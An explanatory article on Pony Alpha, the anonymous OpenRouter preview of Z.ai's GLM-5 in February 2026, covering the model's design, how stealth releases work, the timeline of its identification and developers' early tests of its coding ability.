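# Pony Alpha: the anonymous test of GLM-5 and why AI labs release models without a name

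## Z.ai, GLM-5 and the OpenRouter gateway

Pony Alpha was a large language model that appeared on 6 February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' AI models. It was free and wrote code well, but nobody involved would say who had made it, so developers spent the next few days using it and arguing over its origin. Within a week, the Chinese company Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, confirmed that Pony Alpha was its new flagship model, GLM-5.

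### Z.ai

Z.ai is a Beijing company that builds the GLM family of language models, partly with researchers at Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes Z.ai as the international brand of Zhipu, while TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) treats Zhipu AI as a former name. Investors know the company as Knowledge Atlas Technology, a tag the *South China Morning Post* puts on stories such as Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (2026).

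The company publishes most of its main models for anyone to download and earns money by running them for customers who cannot or prefer not to do so themselves. Some customers pay by use, while others subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, which is meant for programmers. According to Chang, the plan cost about a tenth of what Anthropic charged for its premium tiers in June 2026.

*GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes the company's earlier model, GLM-4.5, as combining reasoning, coding and "agentic" skills in a single model. In agentic work, a model takes actions over many steps instead of only answering a question. GLM-4.7 came later and was the version that GLM-5 replaced.

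Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, four weeks before Pony Alpha appeared. The offering raised $558 million at a valuation of $7.1 billion, according to *GLM-5: China's First Public AI Company Ships a Frontier Model* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The article describes Z.ai as the world's first publicly traded company whose business is foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. The US added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025, according to the same article. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled American goods to the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list. For an AI company, the main loss is lawful access to Nvidia's best chips.

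### GLM-5

Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026. In a statement dated the next day on the Chinese social network Weibo, the company confirmed that the anonymous model on OpenRouter had been GLM-5, as gmt8press reported in *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026). "Wisepilot" is a mistranslation of Zhipu.

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, the numerical values that a network learns in training and that determine its output. It has a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts. GLM-5 has 256 of these, and a small component picks a few for each piece of text. Only about 40 billion parameters, a little over 5%, are therefore active at any step, and the computation needed for an answer depends mostly on that smaller number. GLM-4.5 had 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active,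 so Z.ai more than doubled the total while increasing the active parameters by only about a quarter.

Those pieces of text are tokens. A token is often part of a word, and a component called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Model families usually have their own tokenizers, so the same paragraph can be a different number of tokens in each. Companies also charge by the token. At launch, GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

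A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. GLM-5's is about 200,000 tokens, or very roughly 150,000 words of English, which is enough for a fair-sized software project and a record of what the model has already tried. Comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation at that length, so GLM-5 uses a method from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, that selects the tokens that matter and skips the rest. The GLM-5 Team reports that this cuts that part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

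Z.ai aimed the training at coding agents, programs in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and corrects them, over many steps and with little human input. The paper's subtitle describes a move from "vibe coding", which is asking for a program in loose terms and accepting the result, to "agentic engineering". Z.ai first trained the base model on 27 trillion tokens of text, giving priority to code and reasoning early on. A middle phase then extended the context window from 4,000 tokens to 200,000, with an emphasis on long examples of agentic work. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It covered reasoning first, then agentic tasks, then general use.

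Long tasks make the reinforcement learning stage inefficient because one attempt at a software problem may take far longer than another. If the whole system waits for the slowest attempt, expensive processors sit idle. Z.ai therefore separated the system that generates attempts from the one that updates the model, so that neither has to wait for the other.

GLM-5 has open weights, which means that Z.ai published its parameters for others to download and run. The permissive MIT licence also lets them modify the model and sell the result, provided they keep the copyright notice. Few people can run it at home, however. The Hugging Face article puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, even at reduced numerical precision, and concludes that nearly everyone will rent access instead. While the model was called Pony Alpha, people could use it only remotely, free of charge, because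 Z.ai didn't release the weights until the launch.

The widely repeated claim that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, without Nvidia hardware, is uncertain. TechBriefly reports it as fact, but the Hugging Face article attributes it to Reuters and adds that Z.ai had not confirmed it. In the GLM-5 paper, Z.ai says it adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. According to gmt8press, this adaptation was for inference, meaning running the finished model, which is much less demanding than training it.

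### Rivals and successors

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the leading models in early February 2026, had just come out when Pony Alpha appeared. Z.ai's launch charts compared GLM-5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

Z.ai has since replaced GLM-5 several times. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, was GLM-5 with further post-training, the tuning that follows the main training run. TechBriefly reported that it could work on a single coding task for up to eight hours. GLM-5.2 followed in June. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that it has 753 billion parameters and a context window of one million tokens, five times that of GLM-5.1. In August Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training and acknowledges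 that the model's cybersecurity ability, including its ability to exploit flaws, grew faster than expected. Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks to allow more safety evaluation.

The current version, GLM-5.4, reached Coding Plan subscribers on 23 November and can handle images, which GLM-5 could not, as TechNode reported in *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Other developers got it on 2 December at an unchanged price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). GLM-5.4 is Z.ai's first flagship with a "Loop Transformer" design, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly so that the model does more computation without more parameters. Z.ai's management expects to launch GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, or four times the present size, as 吕 reported in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (2026).

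### How OpenRouter works

OpenRouter is a model gateway, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. It builds no models of its own. Alex Atallah, a co-founder of the digital-collectibles marketplace OpenSea, started it in 2023 with Louis Vichy, as Marks recounts in *OpenRouter* (2026). They set out to save developers from dealing with each AI company's separate account, bill and request format. Without a gateway, a programmer who wants to compare five models may have to write and maintain five connections.

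A developer's program sends the OpenRouter gateway a request containing the name of a model and the text to send it. OpenRouter passes the request to a provider, a company that runs the model on its machines, and returns the answer. A model with open weights may have many providers. In June 2026, Willison found nine offering GLM-5.2 on OpenRouter, almost all at the same price. If one provider fails or slows down, OpenRouter can send the request to another, and a developer with no preferred provider can have OpenRouter choose one by price or speed.

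The developer switches models by changing the name in that one line. This takes seconds and is probably the main reason developers can use an unknown model for real work on its first day. Someone who already uses the gateway needs no new account and hardly any new code to try it.

OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens it processes for each, with separate tables for uses such as coding and finance. Developers consult them to see what their peers have chosen. Token volume is only a rough measure of popularity, and it doesn't measure quality. A model that uses more tokens for the same amount of work ranks higher. Willison cites a finding by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that GLM-5.2 used an average of 43,000 output tokens per test task, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

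Price also distorts the count. A coding agent that rereads 50,000 tokens of a project at each of 40 steps uses two million input tokens. Those would cost $2 at GLM-5's launch price and $10 at Claude Opus 4.6's, before any discount for repeated text. On a free model they cost nothing, so the developer has little reason to limit usage.

OpenRouter's users are mainly software developers, and much of its traffic comes through tools they have built or installed. Marks names developers at the video-call company Zoom and the app-building service Lovable among its users, and reports that the most active application in April 2026 was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had by then used 20.4 trillion tokens. Another such tool is the coding agent Kilo Code. Its maker, Kilo, offered Pony Alpha to its users for free but told them it could not name the lab. Pony Alpha's testers were thus largely programmers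 at work, a narrower group than the public that uses chatbots.

In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for over 10 million developers and companies. Such counts are imprecise, and Marks gives over 500 models and 8 million developers for the same month. OpenRouter was much smaller when Pony Alpha appeared in February. It says its volume grows tenfold or more a year, and at a steady tenfold rate it would have handled around 3 trillion tokens a day that month. It was also still an independent start-up. The payments company Stripe (2026) announced on 10 November that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter, and the headline of PYMNTS's *Stripe Finalizes $7 Billion Deal for AI Firm OpenRouter* gives the deal's value.

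Model names on OpenRouter put the maker before a slash and the model after it, so GLM-5 is "z-ai/glm-5". OpenRouter listed Pony Alpha as "openrouter/pony-alpha", with its own name where the maker's would normally be. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) reproduces the listing, which also gave a creation date, a context window of 200,000 tokens and a sentence recommending the model for coding, agentic work, reasoning and roleplay.

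## What a stealth release is and how Pony Alpha's was run

OpenRouter listed itself in place of Pony Alpha's maker because the model was a stealth release. In a stealth release, a company lets the public use an unlaunched model under a codename and temporarily hides its own identity.

OpenRouter has hosted such releases since April 2025 and now has separate terms for them. Under its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), a company can offer a model anonymously and free for a limited period, and OpenRouter may withhold the company's name from users. Either company can withdraw the model at any time without notice. OpenRouter last updated these terms in September 2026, so Pony Alpha's users may have accepted slightly different ones in February.

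### The parts of a stealth release

Anyone can already use the model, but it is unlaunched, meaning its maker has not yet announced it or offered it under its own name.

People use the codename to select the model in their tools and to refer to it in discussion. On OpenRouter, it is usually an unrelated word followed by "Alpha", the software industry's term for an early version that may still have serious faults.

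OpenRouter knows who made a stealth model but doesn't say, and its listings have dealt with the missing name in several ways. OpenRouter's *New Stealth Model* (2025) presented a model called Cypher Alpha as the work of "Cypher Labs" and stated in the same line that this provider was fictional. Pony Alpha's listing carried OpenRouter's own name, which a newcomer could have taken to mean that OpenRouter had built the model. The listings are now clearer. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page explains that Crouton Alpha, listed on 3 November 2026, was developed and is run by an outside company that has chosen to remain anonymous "during this preview".

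Anyone with an OpenRouter account can use a stealth model there. Access is normally free because the provider receives users' prompts and the model's answers in return. A low price helps attract testers, but a model doesn't have to be free to count as a stealth release.

The anonymous period usually ends when the maker identifies itself at the model's launch. OpenRouter's terms don't require this, so a company whose model did badly could withdraw it and never admit to having made it.

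### Previews, betas, leaks and arena entries

A stealth release has something in common with several other ways in which people encounter a model early.

A named preview differs from a stealth release mainly in that users know who made the unfinished model they are trying. Mistral's *Labs* describes a group of experimental models that the French company offers this way. They are available for a limited time, and Mistral asks developers for feedback and may change them often. It also promises a month's notice before removing one, which users of a stealth model do not get.

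A closed beta restricts access to a chosen group. Omen Alpha, a model from an anonymous maker that appeared on 4 September 2026, came close to this. According to IT之家's *匿名AI模型再现* (2026), only subscribers to OpenCode Go, a $10-a-month plan from the makers of the coding agent OpenCode, could use it, and each received an allowance worth $100. Anyone could subscribe, however, whereas in a stricter closed beta the company picks the testers and often has them sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public may hear nothing until the launch.

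A leak is a disclosure that the maker did not plan as an announcement. Shortly before the launch of GLM-5, developers found code for it in a proposed change to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Particle.news' *AI Model Race Accelerates Into Lunar New Year* reports that they inferred a size of about 745 billion parameters, a context window of about 202,000 tokens and the use of DeepSeek's method for long texts. They were right on all three, with the size correct to within a billion parameters. Developers learned from the leak who was making the model and how it worked but could not try it, whereas with Pony Alpha they could use the model without knowing those facts.

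A stealth release most closely resembles an anonymous entry in a voting arena, a website where visitors compare the work of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2026 a video model called HappyHorse appeared without a maker's name in the arena run by Artificial Analysis. It took first place ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou, and a few days later Alibaba confirmed that it was the maker, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园). Arena visitors usually see one answer at a time from a model they did not pick, whereas a developer on OpenRouter can select the stealth model by its codename and use it all week on a real project.

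### Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha

Anonymous testing started in chatbot arenas. By April 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the best-known arena, had a policy of letting companies test unreleased models there under disguised names (Willison, 2024). LMSYS counted a model as unreleased only if its weights were not open and no public service offered it, so Pony Alpha would have stopped qualifying on the day OpenRouter listed it.

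OpenRouter listed its first stealth model, Quasar Alpha, on 3 April 2025. Its announcement, *“Stealth” model* (2025), described Quasar as a "prerelease" of a coming model from "one of the model labs", with a context window of a million tokens and a particular strength in coding. It also said this was the first time all OpenRouter users could try such a model before its public release. Users could send comments to the lab through a thread on the chat service Discord.

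The idea came from OpenAI, which offered OpenRouter an unreleased model to try, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). Roo Code makes a coding agent, and its article quotes a member of the OpenRouter team. The team had about 24 hours between getting approval and opening the model to the public, and spent them checking its responses for anything that would reveal OpenAI as the maker. The team expected expert users to work out who made it anyway, and needed the secret to hold only reasonably well for a two-week trial. The team made up the codenames itself, reportedly with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

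A week after Quasar, on 10 April, OpenRouter added Optimus Alpha. OpenRouter's second *“Stealth” model* notice (2025) described Optimus as a general-purpose model that was also excellent for coding. Optimus again had a context window of a million tokens and was free "during the stealth period".

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April, and OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) identified both anonymous models as tests of the largest of its three sizes. OpenRouter shut off free access the same day and returned an error to any program still requesting Quasar or Optimus. It chose not to redirect those requests to GPT-4.1. That model cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, so a redirect could have run up a bill before the developer noticed.

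Quasar had been anonymous for 11 days and Optimus for four. Later stealth releases have lasted about as long. Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha ran for a week in March 2026. Z.ai ran another test in August with Ox Alpha, which it acknowledged after six days, The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* reports. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, according to IT之家. American companies had used the method more in 2025. Besides OpenAI, they included Elon Musk's xAI, which tested Grok 4.1 Fast as Sherlock Alpha, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*.

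### The chronology of Pony Alpha

OpenRouter listed Pony Alpha on Friday 6 February 2026. OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* (2026) describes the model in one sentence, which names its strengths, calls it "cutting-edge" and recommends it for "hands-on coding and real-world use". A note below warns that the provider logs all prompts and answers.

OpenRouter left out the number of parameters, the design and any test scores. It could have given the size while keeping the model anonymous, as it did a month later when it listed the equally anonymous Hunter Alpha at one trillion parameters. Developers had to try Pony Alpha to find out how good it was, and many did. OpenRouter processed more than 40 billion tokens for it on the first day, according to the Hugging Face article.

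Kilo announced the model separately to users of its coding agent. Its post is undated, but the Chinese financial site Taibo had drawn on it by the evening of 10 February. Kilo told users that Pony Alpha was "definitely still an alpha release" and that it wanted to see how they pushed the model's limits before taking it "out of stealth". It encouraged them to use the model in Kilo League, a competition among its users. It also praised the model as a "workhorse" built for consistent results in production. Few engineers would use an alpha release in software that customers depend on, so this praise reads more like advertising than a description of the test.

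By the start of the following week, Pony Alpha was at the top of OpenRouter's popularity rankings, according to Lv's *Zhipu AI Pops After Chinese Startup Launches New Foundation Model* for Yicai. On Tuesday 10 February, Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) cited unnamed informed sources who said the model was Z.ai's forthcoming GLM-5. Z.ai had still said nothing in public.

Z.ai launched GLM-5 on Wednesday 11 February. On 12 February it confirmed, in the Weibo statement and to Lv, that Pony Alpha had been GLM-5. Kilo published its own announcement, *The Secret is Out*, and offered GLM-5 free for a limited time under its real name. Z.ai then described the anonymous release in its technical paper, which it submitted on 17 February, according to SemiAnalysis.

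Several published accounts get these dates wrong or disagree about them. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Pony Alpha appeared on 8 February. OpenRouter's listing gives a creation date of 6 February, and a copy of the listing that davedean posted on the 8th shows the same date. CGTN may have mistaken the day discussion of the model spread for the day it appeared. Kilo's statement that people had been talking about Pony Alpha "for the past few weeks" can't be right either, because the anonymous period lasted less than a week.

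Most accounts give 11 February as the launch date, but Caixin Global (2026) gives the 12th, in a timeline that it labels as AI-generated. GLM-5 was out on the 11th in China, so the time difference with the United States does not explain the discrepancy. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* (2026) was on an Indian newspaper's site at 19:55 Indian time that day, which was 22:25 in Beijing. A fuller version of the Reuters story, also datelined Beijing, 11 February, cites the company's press release, and CGTN puts the launch "late on February 11".

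Time zones may still explain part of the confusion, and Z.ai may not have published the weights at the same time as it launched the model. According to gmt8press, Z.ai said on Weibo on 12 February that it was publishing the weights "starting today". Willison's post *GLM-5*, dated 11 February, describes the 1.51-terabyte model as already available on Hugging Face. Both dates can be right, because 11 February on the American west coast lasted until four in the afternoon of the 12th in Beijing. The simplest account is that Z.ai announced the model on the evening of the 11th, then released the weights and the Weibo statement overnight or the next morning.

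Willison also used GLM-5 through OpenRouter that day, where it was listed under its own name. Pony Alpha had been anonymous for five days counting to the launch, or six counting to Z.ai's first dated confirmation.

### Was Pony Alpha the finished GLM-5?

OpenRouter's page for Pony Alpha now opens by describing the model as "an early testing version of GLM-5". *GLM-5*, Z.ai's paper on the model, instead describes the "bold decision to release GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter". If OpenRouter is right, developers spent that week testing a slightly different model from the one Z.ai later published.

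Any difference between Pony Alpha and the released GLM-5 would be between checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in training. Two late checkpoints of the same model have the same design, size and tokenizer and usually behave alike, but the newer one may be better at some tasks and occasionally worse at others. Five days is far too short to train a new base model of GLM-5's size but long enough for some further tuning. Z.ai could also have listed a checkpoint that was already a few weeks old.

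OpenRouter's line is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears to be a standard notice that OpenRouter adds once a maker has come forward. OpenRouter's *Hunter Alpha* (2026) has the same sentence, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro in place of GLM-5, and 极客公园 mentions a similar label on the page for Elephant Alpha, an anonymous model from the Chinese company Ant. The line is also missing from a copy of OpenRouter's *Pony Alpha* page stored on 27 February, more than two weeks after the launch.

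For Hunter Alpha, the phrase matches the description given by its maker, Xiaomi, which called the model an "early internal test build" on 18 March, according to AlgeriaTech. OpenRouter may have adopted the wording then and also used it on Pony Alpha's page, but this is a guess. Z.ai is not known to have said anything similar about Pony Alpha.

Z.ai's statements don't settle the matter either. The passage in the paper is from a short closing section called "Easter Eggs", which celebrates the model's reception and gives no technical details of the test. It uses "Pony Alpha (GLM-5)" as though the two names were interchangeable. The Weibo statement also treats them as interchangeable, saying that developers had been building applications with GLM-5 since its anonymous launch. But a company would probably write this way about a slightly earlier checkpoint too. Kilo used both descriptions within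 a week, first calling the model an alpha release and then writing that it "is actually GLM-5".

The GPT-4.1 test suggests that a model tested anonymously may differ from the one later launched. OpenRouter listed Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha separately, with different descriptions, and later identified both as tests of GPT-4.1. OpenAI would have had little reason to run identical copies under two names, so at least one probably differed from the GPT-4.1 it launched.

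Outsiders have no good way to check whether Pony Alpha was the same checkpoint as the published GLM-5. Counting tokens, as davedean did, can link Pony Alpha to Z.ai's family of models but, as davedean points out, cannot distinguish two versions with the same tokenizer. Someone who had saved Pony Alpha's answers could send the same prompts to GLM-5 and compare the results. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, and their answers also depend on how the provider runs them, including the numerical precision and any hidden instructions. Two copies of the same checkpoint could give noticeably different answers under different settings.

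Z.ai has not said which checkpoint it ran, but Pony Alpha was most likely either the published GLM-5 or a checkpoint very close to it. Developers' findings from that week should therefore be a fair guide to GLM-5's general abilities. They are a poorer guide to its small faults, since Z.ai may have corrected some of them before the launch.

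## What developers reported while the maker was unknown

Before Z.ai identified itself as the maker, most published comments on Pony Alpha were favourable, but few were based on careful testing. The evidence consists of usage counts, descriptions of single programs the model wrote, and a few trials in which someone gave it a planned series of tasks.

### Usage counts

The figure of more than 40 billion tokens on the first day comes from the Hugging Face article *GLM-5*, which was published after the launch and gives no source. It probably came from OpenRouter, which charts token volume on each model's page. The figure is believable because Xiaomi's Hunter Alpha, also free, had processed more than 160 billion tokens by its first Sunday, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis that cites OpenRouter's statistics. That is 30 to 40 billion a day.

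OpenRouter was processing more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, a study of its traffic. Pony Alpha's first-day traffic would have been about 4% of that, or a little over 1% if OpenRouter had grown to 3 trillion a day by February. Either share is large for a new model with no known maker on a service that offers hundreds of others.

It is unclear whether Pony Alpha's first-day total of 40 billion tokens covers a full 24 hours or much less. The Chinese outlet AI前线 reported in *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra* that Union Alpha, another free stealth model, processed about 2 billion tokens on its first day in September 2026. Yet the same article, apparently written the day after the listing, gives a running total of more than 100 billion. The most likely explanation is that OpenRouter listed Union Alpha late in a calendar day and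 counted only the remaining hours.

The token count also doesn't show how many people used the model. The 40 billion tokens could have come from 20,000 long coding-agent sessions of two million tokens each, or from 40 million short questions of a thousand tokens each. Some of the traffic may have come from agents running unattended. The blog algieg has unsigned notes on how to connect Pony Alpha to OpenClaw, an agent that can answer messages on WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack by itself.

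The model was free, which must explain part of the volume. At Claude Opus 4.6's rate, 40 billion input tokens would have cost $200,000. Without that expense, a developer could let an agent run all night or repeat a failed task ten times, and every failure would have added to the total. High usage could therefore come from users who were struggling with the model as well as from those who were delighted with it.

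极客公园 argues that many developers abroad have heard of Chinese AI companies but never used their models, and might not try a new one released under the company's name. A mysterious codename and free access make them more likely to click. Kilo promoted the model by suggesting that anyone who won its competition with Pony Alpha should tell everyone they had used an unreleased model.

Quality probably mattered too, since few programmers keep using a bad coding model just because it is free. Figures on how many people came back after their first try, or stayed once they had to pay, would be better evidence of quality than token counts, but none have come out for Pony Alpha.

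The claims about its rank are harder to reconcile. Lv reported that Pony Alpha had reached the top of OpenRouter's popularity rankings by the start of the following week. Ahmed (2026), in *I Tested GLM5 Pony Alpha*, found it tenth on the programming leaderboard. Both could be right, because OpenRouter ranks models separately for different uses and the two lists may have covered different periods. A model listed on a Friday also has little usage to count at first in a weekly ranking.

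However, it would be surprising if Pony Alpha ranked first by total volume, since it had 1% to 4% of OpenRouter's traffic and a few well-known models usually attract much of the use. Lv may have meant a ranking by searches or by recent growth. Other accounts were less careful. The title of one unsigned, undated page, *The #1 Model on OpenRouter Came Out of Nowhere*, omits what the model was first in.

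### Single demonstrations

The most striking demonstrations were games. One was a clone of Pokémon Ruby, the 2002 Game Boy Advance game, built in three hours. Another was a Minecraft-style project. According to *What is Pony Alpha?*, an unsigned website about the model, that project took two hours and came to 170 kilobytes of JavaScript code. The site also credits Pony Alpha with building an API proxy, a program that relays requests between other programs, in seven minutes. It describes the proxy as complete, with web pages, server code and a database.

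At ordinary line lengths, 170 kilobytes is roughly 4,000 to 5,000 lines of code. Producing that much coherent code in an afternoon is an achievement for a model, provided the code works. But size is a poor measure of a program, because repetitive code is longer than neat code that does the same job. The word "clone" is vague too, since a clone of Pokémon Ruby could be anything from a single town with a character who walks around it to a game with battles, an inventory and saved games.

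The reports also omit the number of attempts, any failures, and the result of giving another model the same request. These omissions matter because people choose which results to share. Suppose a model can produce a working game from a certain prompt one time in five. If ten developers each try it once, there is an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. A developer who succeeds is the most likely to post about it, so readers see a success and no failures.

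If the Minecraft-style game worked, Pony Alpha could write a large and fairly complicated program at least once, which many earlier models could not. A developer deciding whether to rely on the model would also need to know how often it succeeds at such tasks.

The terms of the test may also have influenced which projects developers chose. The provider kept every prompt, so algieg's notes advise against giving the model proprietary or confidential data. Developers who followed that advice would have tried it on games, drawings and imaginary companies rather than their employers' software.

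### Ahmed's tests

Ahmed gave the model a longer series of tasks over about three days and described what worked and what went wrong. Ahmed had already concluded that the model was GLM-5 when the article appeared on 10 February, the day before the launch.

Ahmed started with drawings in SVG, an image format made of written instructions such as "draw a curve from here to there". A language model has to write these without seeing the picture, so a drawing is a quick test of whether it can keep track of shapes and positions. Pony Alpha drew an animated butterfly that Ahmed judged, by impression and without a scoring method, to be perhaps 85% as good as Claude Opus 4.6's, which had smoother colours and more refined outlines. Pony Alpha also drew a watch face whose gears meshed and turned at the right relative speeds.

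Ahmed next had Pony Alpha build a landing page for an invented start-up, with a price table, a carousel of testimonials and a contact form. Ahmed called the code "production-quality" but found redundant code and a menu that disappeared behind the top of the page on phones. Ahmed compared these bugs to the work of a competent junior developer. They are minor and easy to fix, though a company would have to fix the menu before publishing the page.

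The most ambitious request was for a simulated computer desktop that runs in a web browser, with at least five working applications. Pony Alpha produced it from a single prompt and called it "Pony OS". Windows opened, moved and overlapped correctly, and Ahmed played three rounds of its Minesweeper. The dark-mode switch did nothing, some windows could slide off the screen, and the eraser in the paint program left marks. The desktop's own browser could not load real pages and the weather forecast was made up, but Ahmed doesn't count either as a fault, because real pages would have needed a separate server and the forecast was only a demonstration.

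Ahmed also asked for a Minecraft-like game. In the first version, the player could walk around a generated landscape and add or remove blocks, but the lighting was flat, surfaces flickered where sections of terrain met, and new blocks sometimes attached to the wrong side. When Ahmed asked for a second version, Pony Alpha fixed the flickering and improved the look of the blocks. New blocks still sometimes attached to the wrong side, and the game now sometimes placed two at once. Programmers who work with coding models will recognise this pattern of fixing one thing and breaking another, which a screenshot of the finished game would not have shown.

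Ahmed concluded that the model was strong at writing a whole program in one pass but weaker at work that took many steps and used outside tools, and advised against using it for such agentic tasks, which OpenRouter's listing recommended it for. But according to algieg, Pony Alpha was on a par with Claude Opus 4.5 in agentic work, and *The #1 Model on OpenRouter Came Out of Nowhere* refers to many developers who found it stable over several steps.

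None of these accounts includes how many agentic tasks anyone tried or how many the model finished, so they can't settle the disagreement. A model can be good at single programs and unreliable over long tasks, because a small chance of error at each step adds up. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, will complete a 40-step task only about 45% of the time. Agents can often notice and correct their errors, which improves the odds, but longer tasks are still much harder to finish. Two testers with tasks of different lengths could easily have formed opposite opinions.

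Ahmed's article may also be unreliable as a first-hand record. It lists a platform called "Hilo", presumably Kilo, and calls DeepSeek's sparse attention "DC sparse attention". These look like speech transcription errors, so parts of the article may come from a video or recording. Ahmed also gives two accounts of the discovery, first saying it happened on OpenRouter's leaderboard and later that it happened through blind comparisons in a chatbot arena. The faults reported in the programs are specific enough to suggest that someone did run them, but it is less certain that Ahmed did.

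### The Zhidx trial

On 9 February the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx published a five-task trial of Pony Alpha. It asked the model for a dashboard, an SVG scene, a program that visualises an algorithm, and a clone of the farming game Stardew Valley. The fifth task was to repair a messy finance program that the model had helped write.

The tasks cover a wider range of skills than a single demonstration does. A dashboard arranges figures and charts on one screen. Anyone can see at a glance whether it looks right, but checking that it calculates the figures correctly takes longer. The visualiser has a stricter standard of success because each movement on the screen has to match what the algorithm does, so even an attractive animation fails if it sorts numbers in the wrong order.

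Stardew Valley is harder to imitate because its parts depend on one another. Crops grow as days pass, the player sells them for money, and the money buys seeds for the next planting. A model can write each part correctly and still produce a broken game if a harvested crop never reaches the player's inventory. A clone is therefore a reasonable test of whether the model can make the parts of a design work together, but a weak test of precision, because the player has no detailed specification to check it against and the model can leave out difficult features.

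The finance program comes closest to the paid work of most programmers, who spend much of their time changing existing code. A model writing a new game can choose its own structure, but to repair old code it has to work out what the code does, find the fault and fix it without breaking the rest. Mistakes are also harder to see in a finance program, which can run smoothly and still show a wrong total.

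Pony Alpha had helped write the program, which makes the result harder to interpret. The model may have repaired this code more easily than it would have repaired code written by others, because it tends to name and arrange things in similar ways each time. It may also have caused some of the mess, in which case the task is evidence of a weakness as well as a strength. A better test would have used a program written by someone else, run automatic checks before and after the repair, and given the same program to two or three other models.

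Five tasks are too few to measure reliability. A model that fails one such task in five on average would still complete all five about a third of the time. The trial could show what kind of work Pony Alpha could do and where its results needed attention, which could help someone decide whether to spend an evening with the model. The trial could not establish that Pony Alpha was better than its rivals or that it would succeed again with the same request.

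### Speed and other complaints

Kilo advertised Pony Alpha as a fast model, promising "snappier inference" and warning that developers soon abandon a slow model. The only specific measurement from the anonymous period, about 18 tokens a second, appears in algieg's notes, which describe that speed as competitive with Claude Opus 4.5's. The notes also mention an unnamed "creator" who knew the model's identity, so they are probably a summary of someone's video.

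Eighteen tokens a second is about 13 English words a second, much faster than people read. That is fast enough for a short conversation but slow for a long program, because Pony Alpha was a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. According to algieg, users could choose between three levels of effort, which used roughly 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens allowed for a reply on reasoning. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the highest setting could mean 12 minutes of reasoning before the answer began.

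The same setting would leave only about 3,300 tokens for the program, or a few hundred lines. Ahmed's sample request had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which would have left about 800 at the highest effort. Ahmed advised raising the limit for coding. Some disappointing results may therefore have come from users' settings that left the model too few tokens to finish.

The measured speed also gives a rough check on the demonstrations. At 18 tokens a second, 170 kilobytes of JavaScript would take around 40 to 45 minutes to write, so two hours is credible once reasoning and corrections are included. In seven minutes the model could have written only about 7,500 tokens, including its reasoning, so the "complete" API proxy must have been quite a small program, unless the model was running much faster that day.

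Ahmed found that the model answered faster than expected for one so capable. It slowed down as the input grew from 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, but Ahmed still found it practical for development. Speed on a gateway depends on the provider's machines and how many people are using them, so different users could have had quite different experiences in the same week.

After the launch, SCRP, a computing service at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that ran GLM-5 on its own hardware, was less impressed. Its notice, *GLM-5; maintenance on Feb. 20* (2026), warned that GLM-5 ran much slower than GLM-4.7 because of the model's size, its tendency to think for longer, and software that the service had not yet optimised. GLM-5 spent 120 seconds on a simple Mathematical Olympiad problem. The size and longer thinking are properties of the model itself, so they would probably have slowed Pony Alpha too.

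Ahmed had several smaller complaints. Pony Alpha sometimes used Chinese variable names or comments in its code unless told to use English. Its comments could be wordy. It also needed detailed prompts, and a request for just a landing page produced something generic. Ahmed also advised against using it for very precise numerical work, but described no failed test. The published accounts contain hardly any mention of outages. This does not prove that the service was reliable, since people who get an error from a free model can quickly switch to another and have little reason to write about it.

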